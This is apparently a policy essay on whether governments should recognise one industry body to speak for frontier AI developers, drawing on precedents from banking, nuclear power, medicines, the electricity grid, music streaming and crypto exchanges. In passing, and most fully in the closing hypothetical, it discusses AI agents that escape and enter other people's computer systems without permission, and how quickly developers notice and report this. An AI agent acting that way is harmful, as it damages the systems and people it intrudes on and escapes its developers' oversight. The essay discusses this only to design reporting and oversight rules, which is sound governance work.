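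Something close to this happened in November 2026. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement, the first model it had released to the public at that level, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that a week earlier, Anthropic had told prospective investors in a filing that it had met its own threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. The day before the filing, Anthropic had published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, but an official could not tell from these labels which company was closer to automating its research.

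Even people who use the same definition can disagree about whether a model meets it. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

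Companies' thresholds for other risks match even less well. On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cyberattacks, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks, although Amodei's proposed federal tests would cover them.

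The terms also change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. In April, it had to explain that "doubling" referred to progress in AI, not its researchers' productivity, because readers pointed out that the wording allowed either meaning. OpenAI was rewriting its framework by August, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

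Anthropic had hoped that policies like its own would become voluntary industry standards. In February it admitted that only some of its hopes had come true, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. In its current policy, Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and recommends that third parties judge all the relevant developers.

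SAFA or a similar standards body could produce common definitions faster than five separate companies could, but its members might choose lax ones. If one member proposes a twofold increase in speed as the threshold and another proposes a fivefold increase, they may agree on the fivefold figure because it would bind them later. A mistake in a shared threshold would also affect every developer at once.

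A regulator could get much of the benefit without agreeing on a threshold. It could ask every developer for the same measurements, such as how long each of its last three models took to develop and how much of the research AI agents did without help. Companies could keep their own labels, and officials would compare the measurements.

Even with a common vocabulary, someone would still have to check the figures. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, reports that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but none tested it for self-improvement.

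### British banks merge their associations

Three other industries have moved towards a single trade body, and their experience suggests what AI developers could expect. British banks did it to cut duplication. In 2015 a big bank might have paid fees to the British Bankers' Association, the Council of Mortgage Lenders and separate bodies for payment cards, payment systems, fraud and lending against business assets. That year several large lenders commissioned a review of their trade associations from Ed Richards, a former head of the communications regulator Ofcom, who recommended combining them.

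UK Finance opened on 1 July 2017 with about 300 member firms and took over most of the work of six organisations. The government did not order the merger or give the new body a monopoly. The Building Societies Association, which represents customer-owned lenders, stayed independent, and other associations still speak for investment banks and newer payment companies. The merger removed a lot of duplication and gave officials one main counterpart on retail banking.

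It did not give that counterpart the power to commit the whole industry. In 2019 a group of banks signed a voluntary code on refunding customers whom criminals had tricked into sending money. Banks applied the code unevenly, and many payment firms never signed it. Parliament gave the payments regulator new powers in 2023, and refunds became compulsory in October 2024. The regulator had planned a limit of £415,000 for each claim, but cut it to £85,000 shortly before the rules began. Smaller payment firms had campaigned for a lower limit through their own group, the Payments Association, so officials heard separately from the companies that would be hurt most by large refunds.

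UK Finance both lobbies and shares intelligence about fraud, but an AI body would probably find it harder to combine lobbying with collecting incident reports. A bank that reports a fraud is usually describing a crime committed by an outsider, whereas an AI developer that reports an escaped agent is describing its own failure. The developer would be more reluctant to give the details to an organisation that also runs the industry's political campaigns.

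### The nuclear industry's single voice

Before 1987, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could receive dozens of separate answers from nuclear utilities to the same technical question. That year the utilities set up the Nuclear Management and Resources Council to deal with the NRC on questions that affected many plants, but each utility still dealt with the NRC directly about its own licence and inspections.

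In 1988 the NRC required every plant to show that it could cope for a time without normal or emergency alternating current, which runs the main cooling pumps. The Council wrote a method for calculating how long a plant had to last, and the NRC accepted it as one way of complying. In 1991 the NRC adopted a rule on monitoring the maintenance of safety equipment. The Council published guidance in 1993, the NRC endorsed it that year, and the rule took effect in 1996. In both cases the NRC decided what plants had to achieve, the industry proposed how, and the NRC approved the proposal in public. A utility could try to justify a different method.

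In 1994 the Council merged with three other organisations to form the Nuclear Energy Institute. Those three had handled lobbying, publicity and the nuclear work of the electricity companies' association. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which carries out confidential plant reviews, stayed out of the merger. A plant manager could therefore admit a weakness to visiting colleagues without telling the industry's lobbyists.

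After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the Nuclear Energy Institute proposed that plants keep portable pumps and generators for extreme emergencies. The NRC endorsed its guidance in 2012, less than 18 months after the accident. Critics such as the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that companies had begun buying equipment before the NRC had settled its requirements, making it harder for the NRC to ask for something more expensive. A single body can get a whole industry to act quickly, but it also gets to propose terms before the regulator has set its own.

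Adding political lobbying created a different problem. NextEra Energy, which owned several reactors, left the Nuclear Energy Institute in 2018 because it opposed the institute's support for federal help to struggling coal and nuclear plants. It then sued, alleging that the institute had threatened to cut off its access to a database companies use to clear workers to enter nuclear plants. If the body that speaks for an industry also controls a service companies cannot do without, a company that disagrees about policy may be unable to leave. A single AI body that both ran a shared incident database and lobbied Congress would have the same power over Meta.

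Of the three cases, the nuclear one best supports a single technical counterpart, but the problems there were fairly uniform. American reactors came from four manufacturers and shared many parts. The most similar problems in AI are probably protecting model weights and reporting incidents, which developers could handle in similar ways even if they disagree about how fast to build.

### Medicine prices and the companies that left

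Britain has gone further in law, through the National Health Service Act 2006, which lets ministers agree a voluntary pricing scheme with whatever body appears to them to represent the manufacturers and suppliers of medicines. In practice they negotiate with the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), which has agreed a succession of schemes since 1957. A company can decline to join, but it then falls under a separate statutory scheme whose terms ministers set.

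The 2019 agreement let the health service's spending on branded medicines grow by 2 per cent a year. If sales grew faster, companies paid back a percentage of their revenue from eligible sales to cover the excess. The rate rose from 5.1 per cent in 2021 to 26.5 per cent in 2023, after demand had recovered from the pandemic.

The American companies AbbVie and Eli Lilly left the scheme in January 2023, complaining that its repayments penalised innovation and made Britain a poor place to invest. They still had to make repayments under the statutory scheme, and ministers soon set its rate at a similar level. The departures were therefore largely a protest, but they showed ministers how strongly two large companies felt while the ABPI was still trying to get a better deal for everyone.

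The ABPI and the government agreed a new five-year scheme in November 2023. It raised the permitted growth rate for spending each year, to 4 per cent by 2027, and the government expected it to save the health service £14 billion. The generic manufacturers' association, some of whose members also pay under the scheme, had gone to court over its exclusion from the talks, but ministers still made the agreement with the ABPI alone. The ABPI had suspended Novo Nordisk that March for breaking its rules on promoting medicines, so one of the largest suppliers lost its part in the ABPI's business while the talks were under way.

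Under the new scheme, the repayment rate for newer medicines rose from 15.1 per cent in 2024 to 22.9 per cent in 2025, well above what companies had expected. The two sides began an early review, but it collapsed in August 2025, when the ABPI declined to put the government's final offer to a vote of its members. Ministers valued the offer at about £1 billion over three years. In September the American company Merck abandoned a £1 billion research centre in London, and other companies paused investments.

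The government made concessions that December in a trade deal with the United States, promising to pay more for new medicines and to keep the repayment rate at or below 15 per cent from 2026. The ABPI had spent months asking for a lower rate, but ministers made the promise to the US government, after individual companies had withheld investment and the US president had threatened tariffs on medicines.

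Frontier AI companies would have at least as much influence outside an official channel as inside it. They could withhold a model from Britain or Australia, or ask the White House to intervene. A recognised body would give ministers someone to negotiate with, and the British law usefully provides a statutory scheme for companies that stay out. But the body could not guarantee that the important decisions were made in those negotiations.

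### What several voices give a regulator

AbbVie, Eli Lilly and NextEra each had to leave an industry group to make their disagreement public. When an industry has several associations, firms can air disagreements earlier and more easily, as the payment firms did over refunds. Dissent is useful to a regulator because it often shows which part of a rule would be hardest to apply.

Comparing accounts also helped in November 2026, when Anthropic's filing, its system card and METR's review together showed that the threshold for automated research was hard to apply. A single body that reviewed the same evidence and announced one verdict might have hidden that uncertainty. Comparison helps only if the accounts come from independent sources. Two associations with the same five funders add little to each other. METR had its own staff and had negotiated the right to report whether Anthropic had redacted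 anything important.

A failure in one organisation also does less damage when others can take over. In April 2023 the Confederation of British Industry, then Britain's best-known business lobby, dismissed its director-general over complaints about his conduct. Newspapers reported more serious allegations against other staff, many large companies left, and ministers stopped dealing with the Confederation for a time. They could still consult the British Chambers of Commerce, the manufacturers' association or the companies themselves. If a statute had required ministers to consult business only through the Confederation, they would have had to choose between a discredited body and no consultation.

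The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* says that governments, companies and research groups increasingly develop their own methods of testing AI, which makes it difficult to compare results or learn from them. It proposes a network of institutes that share methods, and cites the internet as a system that is resilient without a single authority. The same approach would suit industry bodies, which could use common measurements while arguing separately about policy.

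### One body for every country, or one for each

Having a separate industry body in each country would bring back the duplication that a single body is supposed to remove. If Australia, Britain, Canada and the EU each designated a body for frontier AI, much the same companies would join all four, and their local lobbyists would negotiate four agreements, perhaps with different promises in each. Each government could at least supervise its own body and withdraw its designation.

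A shared body would avoid the repetition, but it would probably be American, like the one Hassabis proposes, because most of the leading developers are. An Australian minister could not remove its directors, and an Australian court would struggle to review its decisions. Washington could also restrict what the body told foreigners. An order like the one against Anthropic's models in June 2026 could stop it from showing its test findings to officials in Canberra.

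Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was among 22 leaders who called in September 2026 for common standards, shared incident reports and possibly a new institution under the United Nations, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued that AI's problems were too varied, and geopolitics too complicated, for one global body, and said many people expected several overlapping institutions.

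Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, proposes a way to get common rules without a single body representing developers. In *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December, Trager (2026) called for an international organisation that would set safety standards and certify countries whose laws meet them. Each country would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would not inspect companies. Members would trade advanced chips, cloud computing and the most capable models only with countries that met the standards. The organisation could monitor compliance through data from computing providers and agreements under which developers shared information directly. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) had proposed an earlier version, with controls on both imports and exports.

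Trager's main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering. The G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration, so no parliament had to ratify a treaty. It assesses whether governments regulate their banks properly and lists those that do not. Banks elsewhere then avoid the listed countries, because handling a risky customer badly could bring billions in fines and the loss of access to dollars. He reports that membership has grown from 16 to 40, and that about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply the standards. Writing in Fortune (2026), Shlomit Wagman, who spent years designing and evaluating those standards, also recommends the model for AI, though she calls it far from perfect.

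Trager argues that compliance would be easy to verify because an assessor could read a country's laws and executive orders. One weakness of this argument is that a country can pass a law without applying it. The FATF once relied heavily on checking laws, then began grading how well they worked in practice. In 2022 it reported that 76 per cent of the countries it had assessed had adequate laws and institutions, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but that many were still not effective. An assessor of AI regulation would face the same problem, and would need to know whether a national regulator had engineers who could test a model.

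The threat of exclusion also works differently against the largest producers. A small country that loses its banking connections suffers quickly, whereas Australia would hurt itself if it refused American models. Trager thinks Washington and Beijing would probably join if their trading partners did. Some of those partners have influence over chips, since the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines and South Korea makes much of the memory. It is doubtful that they would use this influence against the United States, and his plan depends a good deal on whether they would.

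If the plan worked, it would deal with conflicting national rules more directly than any industry body could, because governments themselves would agree on the rules. Each country could still consult its developers through one association, several or none.

Drug regulation offers a precedent for standardising paperwork. In 1990 drug regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation. Each region kept its own regulator and association, and together they wrote the Common Technical Document, a standard layout for the evidence in an application to sell a medicine. Europe and Japan made it compulsory in 2003. Regulators still decide separately, and sometimes reach different decisions on the same evidence. AI regulators could agree on a similar file for test results and incidents, so that a developer prepared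 it once and officials in Canberra and Brussels read the same document. Each government would still have to let its developers send that file abroad, including the parts it considers sensitive for national security.

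## How a regulator could designate a body, and on what conditions

Even if governments agreed on a common file for test results, each would still have to decide in its own law whether to give an industry body a role, and on what terms. Lawmakers have designated such bodies in other industries, some long enough ago to have a track record. The United States has one designated body for the electricity grid and two for music streaming, and Japan has one for cryptocurrency exchanges.

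### One standard-writer for the electricity grid

In August 2003 power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees, and the failures that followed cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. NERC had written reliability rules for years, but utilities did not have to follow them. In 2005 Congress added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. The section, as printed in the U.S. Code (2014), lets anyone apply to become the national reliability organisation and lets the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certify one applicant. According to NERC, FERC certified it in July 2006 and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2009.

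To qualify, an applicant had to be independent of the companies that own, run and use the grid, but still give them a fair say in choosing its directors. NERC does both by letting representatives of the industry and its customers elect its trustees, who may not work for the companies it regulates. An applicant also had to divide its fees fairly among electricity users, let the public comment on its proposals and follow impartial procedures when it punished anyone.

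FERC's *Rules Concerning Certification of the Electric Reliability Organization* (eCFR) leave NERC little control over its finances. Every year NERC must send FERC its entire budget, including spending on activities the law does not require, and FERC can reject or change it. NERC may not do work or accept money that FERC considers a significant distraction or a conflict of interest.

NERC files each proposed standard with FERC, which can approve it or send it back. FERC can also order a standard on a particular subject by a set date, but it cannot write one. FERC gives weight to NERC's technical expertise, but does not defer to it on how a standard would affect competition. An AI regulator should make the same distinction, because a body staffed by engineers may well know best how to test a model for deception, but its members will have an interest in whether a smaller rival can afford the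 test.

NERC's fines take effect no sooner than 31 days after it notifies FERC, which may cancel or change them. FERC can also fine companies directly.

The standards process is slow. Companies, customers and public bodies vote on each draft in ten groups. NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025) found that the number of registered voters fell by 15 per cent between 2017 and 2024, and that the two groups for electricity customers were chronically short of members. Some participants said they could not keep up with the number of drafts. The trustees had held the power to finish a standard themselves for more than a decade, but first used it in 2024, when they had to do so twice because the votes had not produced agreement.

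One of those two standards covered power plants in cold weather. After a freeze in Texas in 2011, the industry had settled for voluntary guidance. In February 2021 plants froze again, and more than 200 people died in the storm and the blackouts. FERC could order NERC to write a stronger standard, but then had to wait for it.

In February 2026 the trustees accepted plans for a faster process, including a review of priorities twice a year, according to Mitchell in *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*. NERC can already act more quickly by issuing alerts. In April 2026 the trustees approved one about data centres, some of which had unexpectedly disconnected from the grid. In it, NERC listed actions for grid companies to take and asked them to report whether they had done so. An AI body could similarly warn developers about a new weakness while engineers were still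 debating a permanent rule.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's (FERC's) regulations call for a review of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation's (NERC's) performance after its first three years and every five years after that. RTO Insider's *NERC Wins Another 5 Years as ERO* describes one renewal, in which FERC ordered NERC to audit its regional bodies and improve oversight of its centre for sharing security information. FERC has since accepted NERC's latest assessment, and in 2024 it told NERC to set out how it would measure its own performance, as RTO Insider's *RR24-4* reported. FERC can also withdraw NERC's certification, but no other organisation could quickly take over, so FERC relies on smaller orders. Policymakers and scholars have paid NERC little attention, according to Macey, Welton and Wiseman (2025), in *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era*, although the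 whole economy depends on its work.

### A collective and a coordinator for music streaming

A service that streams a song must pay the owner of the composition as well as the owner of the recording. Services used to license compositions song by song and often could not find the owners. The Music Modernization Act of 2018 replaced this with one licence for all songs, and required the US Copyright Office to designate a non-profit collective to run it. The Act also provided for a coordinator to represent the streaming services. The licence cannot work without a collective, so if no applicant meets the criteria, the Office must choose the one that comes closest, but it can leave the coordinator's position empty.

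An applicant to run the U.S. music licensing collective needed the support of the copyright owners who represented "the greatest percentage" of the market over the previous three years. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Designation of Music Licensing Collective and Digital Licensee Coordinator* (2019) explains how the two applicants disagreed about what this meant. One wanted to count every copyright owner once, so that many independent songwriters could outweigh a few large publishers. The other, which called itself the music industry's consensus candidate, wanted to measure support by royalties. The Office chose royalties because counting owners would have given an amateur with a handful of streams the same weight as a publisher with millions. Only the second group passed that test, and the Office designated it as the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC).

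The losing group raised the serious objection that publishers would gain if the MLC did not look very hard for missing songwriters. If the MLC can't find a song's owner, it eventually shares the unclaimed royalties among the known owners by market share, so a publisher with a quarter of the market would receive about 25 cents of every unclaimed dollar. The Office took the concern seriously but relied on safeguards in the Act, such as a committee on unclaimed royalties with equal numbers of copyright owners and songwriters.

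The services' coordinator, Digital Licensee Coordinator, Inc. (DLC), is the closest American precedent for an officially recognised voice for technology companies. It has a non-voting seat on the MLC's board, takes part in Copyright Office proceedings and negotiates the fee that services pay to run the MLC. The Act bars the DLC and the MLC from lobbying the government on other matters, but leaves services free to speak for themselves. Spotify, Amazon and others have appeared separately before the judges who set royalty rates.

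The Digital Licensee Coordinator (DLC, 2024) called its role narrow, since it has no power over licences and the Act does not regulate its governance. Its largest members pay most of its costs so that small services can join cheaply. The National Music Publishers' Association complained that the DLC and the services' trade association, the Digital Media Association (DIMA), had "essentially become one and the same". The two organisations share staff, and DIMA's chief executive represents the DLC on the MLC's board. The DLC replied that sharing staff was sensible and economical. It probably is, but a ban on lobbying does little to separate two organisations if the same people work for both.

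The services had complaints about the MLC too. DIMA (2024) supported renewing the MLC's designation but wanted it to be neutral between publishers and services, with more oversight from the Copyright Office. The MLC (2025) answered that the services already had a board seat, places on a committee and regular meetings. By then the MLC had also sued Spotify, which was helping to fund it, over how much Spotify owed in royalties.

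The Act requires the Copyright Office to review both designations every five years. The first review began in January 2024 and ended in June 2026, when the Office renewed both. Most of the more than sixty comments strongly supported the existing bodies (U.S. Copyright Office, 2026). Music Business Worldwide's *US Register of Copyrights continues The MLC's designation* reported that the MLC had paid out nearly $4 billion in royalties, and that the Office wanted it to disclose more about its investments and how often it matched songs to their owners. Services had spent a quarter of a billion dollars setting up and running the MLC, according to DIMA's *U.S. Copyright Office's Redesignation of the MLC and DLC* (2026).

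The MLC has clearly done its main job, but the U.S. Copyright Office's review was a weak test of whether anyone could do it better. The Office invites rival applicants only if it has already decided not to renew the MLC's designation (*Periodic Review of the Designations of the Mechanical Licensing Collective*, 2024).

### Japan's crypto exchanges

Japan began requiring cryptocurrency exchanges to register with its Financial Services Agency (FSA) in 2017. In January 2018 thieves took about $530 million in digital coins from one exchange, Coincheck. The registered exchanges then formed the Japan Virtual Currency Exchange Association (JVCEA). Another theft in September, of about $60 million, added to the criticism of the exchanges and the regulator, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Is self-regulation the answer to Japan's cryptocurrency woes?* In October the FSA certified the JVCEA as the industry's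 self-regulatory organisation.

JVCEA writes rules for its members, monitors and audits them, and consults the public on proposed rules. It later gained a second recognition, under the law on financial instruments, to cover crypto derivatives trading. An exchange can legally stay outside JVCEA, but since 2020 the FSA has been able to refuse to register one that has not adopted equivalent rules of its own. An AI law could apply the same arrangement to a developer that distrusts the recognised body.

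The association's first rules were stricter than the law. Yuri Suzuki, a lawyer who follows the industry, told Asian Legal Business in 2018 that she expected them to help restore public trust, but doubted whether the association could find enough staff who understood crypto exchanges. The law later matched some of the rules, including one on keeping most customers' coins offline. When the international exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, customers of its Japanese subsidiary got their money back within months, while most other FTX customers waited years. This was mostly because of Japanese law, but the association had helped establish the practice of keeping coins offline.

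By then the FSA had already given the association an "extremely stern warning" at two meetings in 2021, according to minutes that the Financial Times obtained and CoinDesk (2022) summarised. The association was late with rules against money laundering, and the FSA complained that it could not see how the association reached its decisions. The association introduced a rule in April 2022 requiring exchanges to pass on customers' details when they sent coins to one another, and a similar requirement became law in June 2023. Thieves took about $300 million from another member, DMM Bitcoin, in May 2024. The FSA published a paper in April 2025 reviewing crypto regulation as a whole, including disclosure to investors and the conduct of exchanges.

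The association did well at first, when its members needed to win back customers after a theft. It did worse when the rules mainly benefited the police and banks abroad. King and Lenox's findings on chemical companies and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's accident figures fit the same pattern.

### A lighter form of recognition in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives an industry association legal standing. Under Article 26, people who develop or use AI may set up a Korea AI Promotion Association with the science minister's approval. It can promote the use of AI, collect statistics, train specialists, help companies expand abroad and teach the public about safe AI. The government can help fund this work and give the association further tasks.

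The article recognises the association as a body for promoting AI, and most of the companies the association serves will never train a frontier model. The article does not make the association the industry's negotiator, and it does not require the government to consult the association before writing rules or developers to join it. Other governments could easily copy the provision, but they would still need a separate way to consult frontier developers about safety. If they also used the promotion body for that, officials would be taking safety advice from an organisation whose legal purpose is to increase the use of AI.

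### Nine conditions for a frontier AI body

A regulator that wants one recognised body to speak for frontier developers in its consultations on safety rules could protect itself by attaching nine conditions to the designation, each of which has a drawback.

The designation should list the body's jobs and rule out others, as the Music Modernization Act does for the coordinator. Without a list, a body that officials consult about incident forms could soon be speaking for the industry on copyright or chip exports. But a fixed list may leave out the subject of the next consultation, so the regulator would need a quick way to add subjects after giving public notice.

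Any company whose models pass a capability threshold should be able to join on equal terms, and the regulator should set the threshold. Otherwise the founders could keep out a competitor, or a developer that thinks people exaggerate the risks. But companies will speak less freely in a body that any developer above the threshold can join. Falling participation in NERC's ballots shows that open membership doesn't guarantee that people take part, so the regulator should check each year who does.

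The law should specify how to measure support for the body, since the Copyright Office had to settle that question itself in 2019. A test based on size would let two or three companies choose the body, while a test based on the number of companies would let small developers outvote those that do most of the training. A regulator could require both, and should be free to leave the position empty if no applicant passes, as the Copyright Office can with the coordinator. The safety rules should apply whether or not a body is designated, unlike India's rules for online games, which depended on bodies that the government never recognised.

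A designation should expire after a fixed term unless the regulator renews it, in case the frontier moves and the body no longer represents it. Five years is too long for AI, but a short term needs a quick review. The Copyright Office took about 28 months over its first review, so a two-year term would have ended before the result. A three-year term with a six-month limit on the review would be more realistic, and the regulator should invite rival bodies to apply when the review starts. However, fixed terms would lead the body to spend part of each term campaigning to keep its position, and it might struggle to hire good staff for jobs that could disappear.

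The body should publish the minutes of its decisions and the reasons of members who disagreed. Ordinary minutes are not enough. The April 2026 minutes in NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026) record that the trustees approved the data-centre alert "after discussion", but not what anyone said or how they voted. Japan's regulator had the same problem with JVCEA's decisions. But if the body has to publish every remark, members will settle matters privately before the meeting. A better rule would require it to publish each member's final position and the evidence for it, and allow a delay for details that would help an attacker.

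Every developer should keep the right to write to the regulator directly. A company that loses a vote inside the body could still explain its objection, as Spotify and Amazon can when judges set royalty rates. However, large companies may stop making concessions inside the body because they expect a better deal from ministers, as large Chinese companies did in Kennedy's study. The regulator can reduce this risk by publishing direct submissions alongside the body's own.

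People from outside the industry should have seats on the board, because developers can agree among themselves on a rule that harms everyone else. A majority of outsiders suits a body that tests models, but on one that speaks for developers, two or three would be enough if they could attach their own opinion to each submission. They would need pay and technical help. NERC reserves places for electricity customers on its technical committee, and in 2026 Google held one for large customers and New Jersey's ratepayer advocate held one for small customers. But few organisations can spare someone for this work, which is probably why the customers' voting groups are short of members.

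The body that speaks for developers should not test their models, collect their confidential incident reports or punish them. Otherwise members would hide near misses from it, and nobody would represent them when they object to its tests. As the DLC and DIMA show, the separation has to cover staff, offices and data as well as legal status. The drawback is that a second organisation would need some of the same scarce engineers, and the regulator would have to deal with both.

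Finally, the regulator should be able to write a rule itself if the body misses a deadline or proposes something too weak. Australia's eSafety Commissioner did this for messaging and file storage, but FERC lacks the power to do it. U.S. courts would probably require some such power anyway if the body's proposals were to be binding. The regulator would have to employ enough engineers to use it, so a government that hoped to save money by designating a body would save less than it expected. Members might also stop working hard on proposals if they expected officials to rewrite them.

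### One consultation, two arrangements

Suppose an Australian regulator drafts a rule on AI agents that enter other people's computer systems without permission. A developer would have to report such an incident within 24 hours of noticing it, even if it happened during an internal test. The rule would apply to six developers.

| Developer | Time to notice an escaped agent | View of the draft |
|---|---|---|
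| A | 2 hours | Accepts it |
| B | 5 hours | Accepts it |
| C | 6 hours | Wants 72 hours, counted from when engineers confirm the incident |
| D | 12 hours | Wants the same as C |
| E | 4 days | Wants the same as C, and an exemption for internal tests |
| F | Cannot tell once others run its open model | Wants the rule to cover only models it hosts |

Suppose first that the regulator consults a recognised body that is subject to none of the nine conditions and needs four votes out of six to adopt a position. Only three members want the longer deadline, only E wants to exempt internal tests and only F wants to exclude models that other people run. None of these requests could pass alone, but C, D, E and F can pass all three by trading support. The body then sends the regulator a short letter saying that the industry supports prompt reporting and recommends 72 hours from confirmation, with two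 technical exemptions.

The change proposed in the letter could delay reports considerably. If an agent entered a hospital's computers at nine on Monday morning and the developer's monitoring detected it at three that afternoon, the draft rule would require a report by three on Tuesday. If engineers took until three on Thursday to confirm what had happened, the body's version would let the developer wait until three on Sunday. The hospital could lose five days in which it might have changed its passwords.

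Under these conditions, the body could still vote for the same package, but the regulator would see the votes and the reasons. A and B could write separately that they already meet the 24-hour deadline. An outside board member who ran a hospital's computer security could attach a note about what an attacker can do in five days. The body could also draft one reporting form that fits all six companies' systems, which no single developer would do for the others. The regulator could accept the form and reject the longer deadline.

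Suppose the regulator has no recognised body and asks three associations for comments. Developers A, B and C belong to a safety association, which accepts a 24-hour reporting deadline if the reports stay confidential. C, D and E belong to a general technology association, which asks for 72 hours. F belongs to an association of open-model developers and start-ups.

C's name is now on two contradictory letters, so an official calls to ask which one it means. C explains that it can send a short warning within 24 hours but needs longer to establish the cause. That suggests a better rule would require a brief notice on the first day and a full report within 15 days, the ordinary deadline in California. In its letter, the third association raises a point that the recognised body had traded away as a technical exemption. Once people download F's model, only the company running it can notice an incident,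 so the duty to report should fall on that company.

The associations help the regulator write a better rule but give it more work. The three letters define an incident differently, and officials have to reconcile the definitions and design the form themselves. A small regulator might need two or three extra months, during which no rule would apply. If D had belonged to no association, it might not have commented at all, and officials would have had to notice that it was missing.

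Under either arrangement, the regulator might not learn that E takes four days to notice an escaped agent, because E would have no reason to mention it to competitors or to its association. This is the most dangerous fact in the table, because a deadline that starts when a developer notices an incident does not protect a hospital during the four days before that. The regulator would probably need a separate rule on monitoring, and it would find that out only if it could require each developer to say how long it takes to notice an escape.
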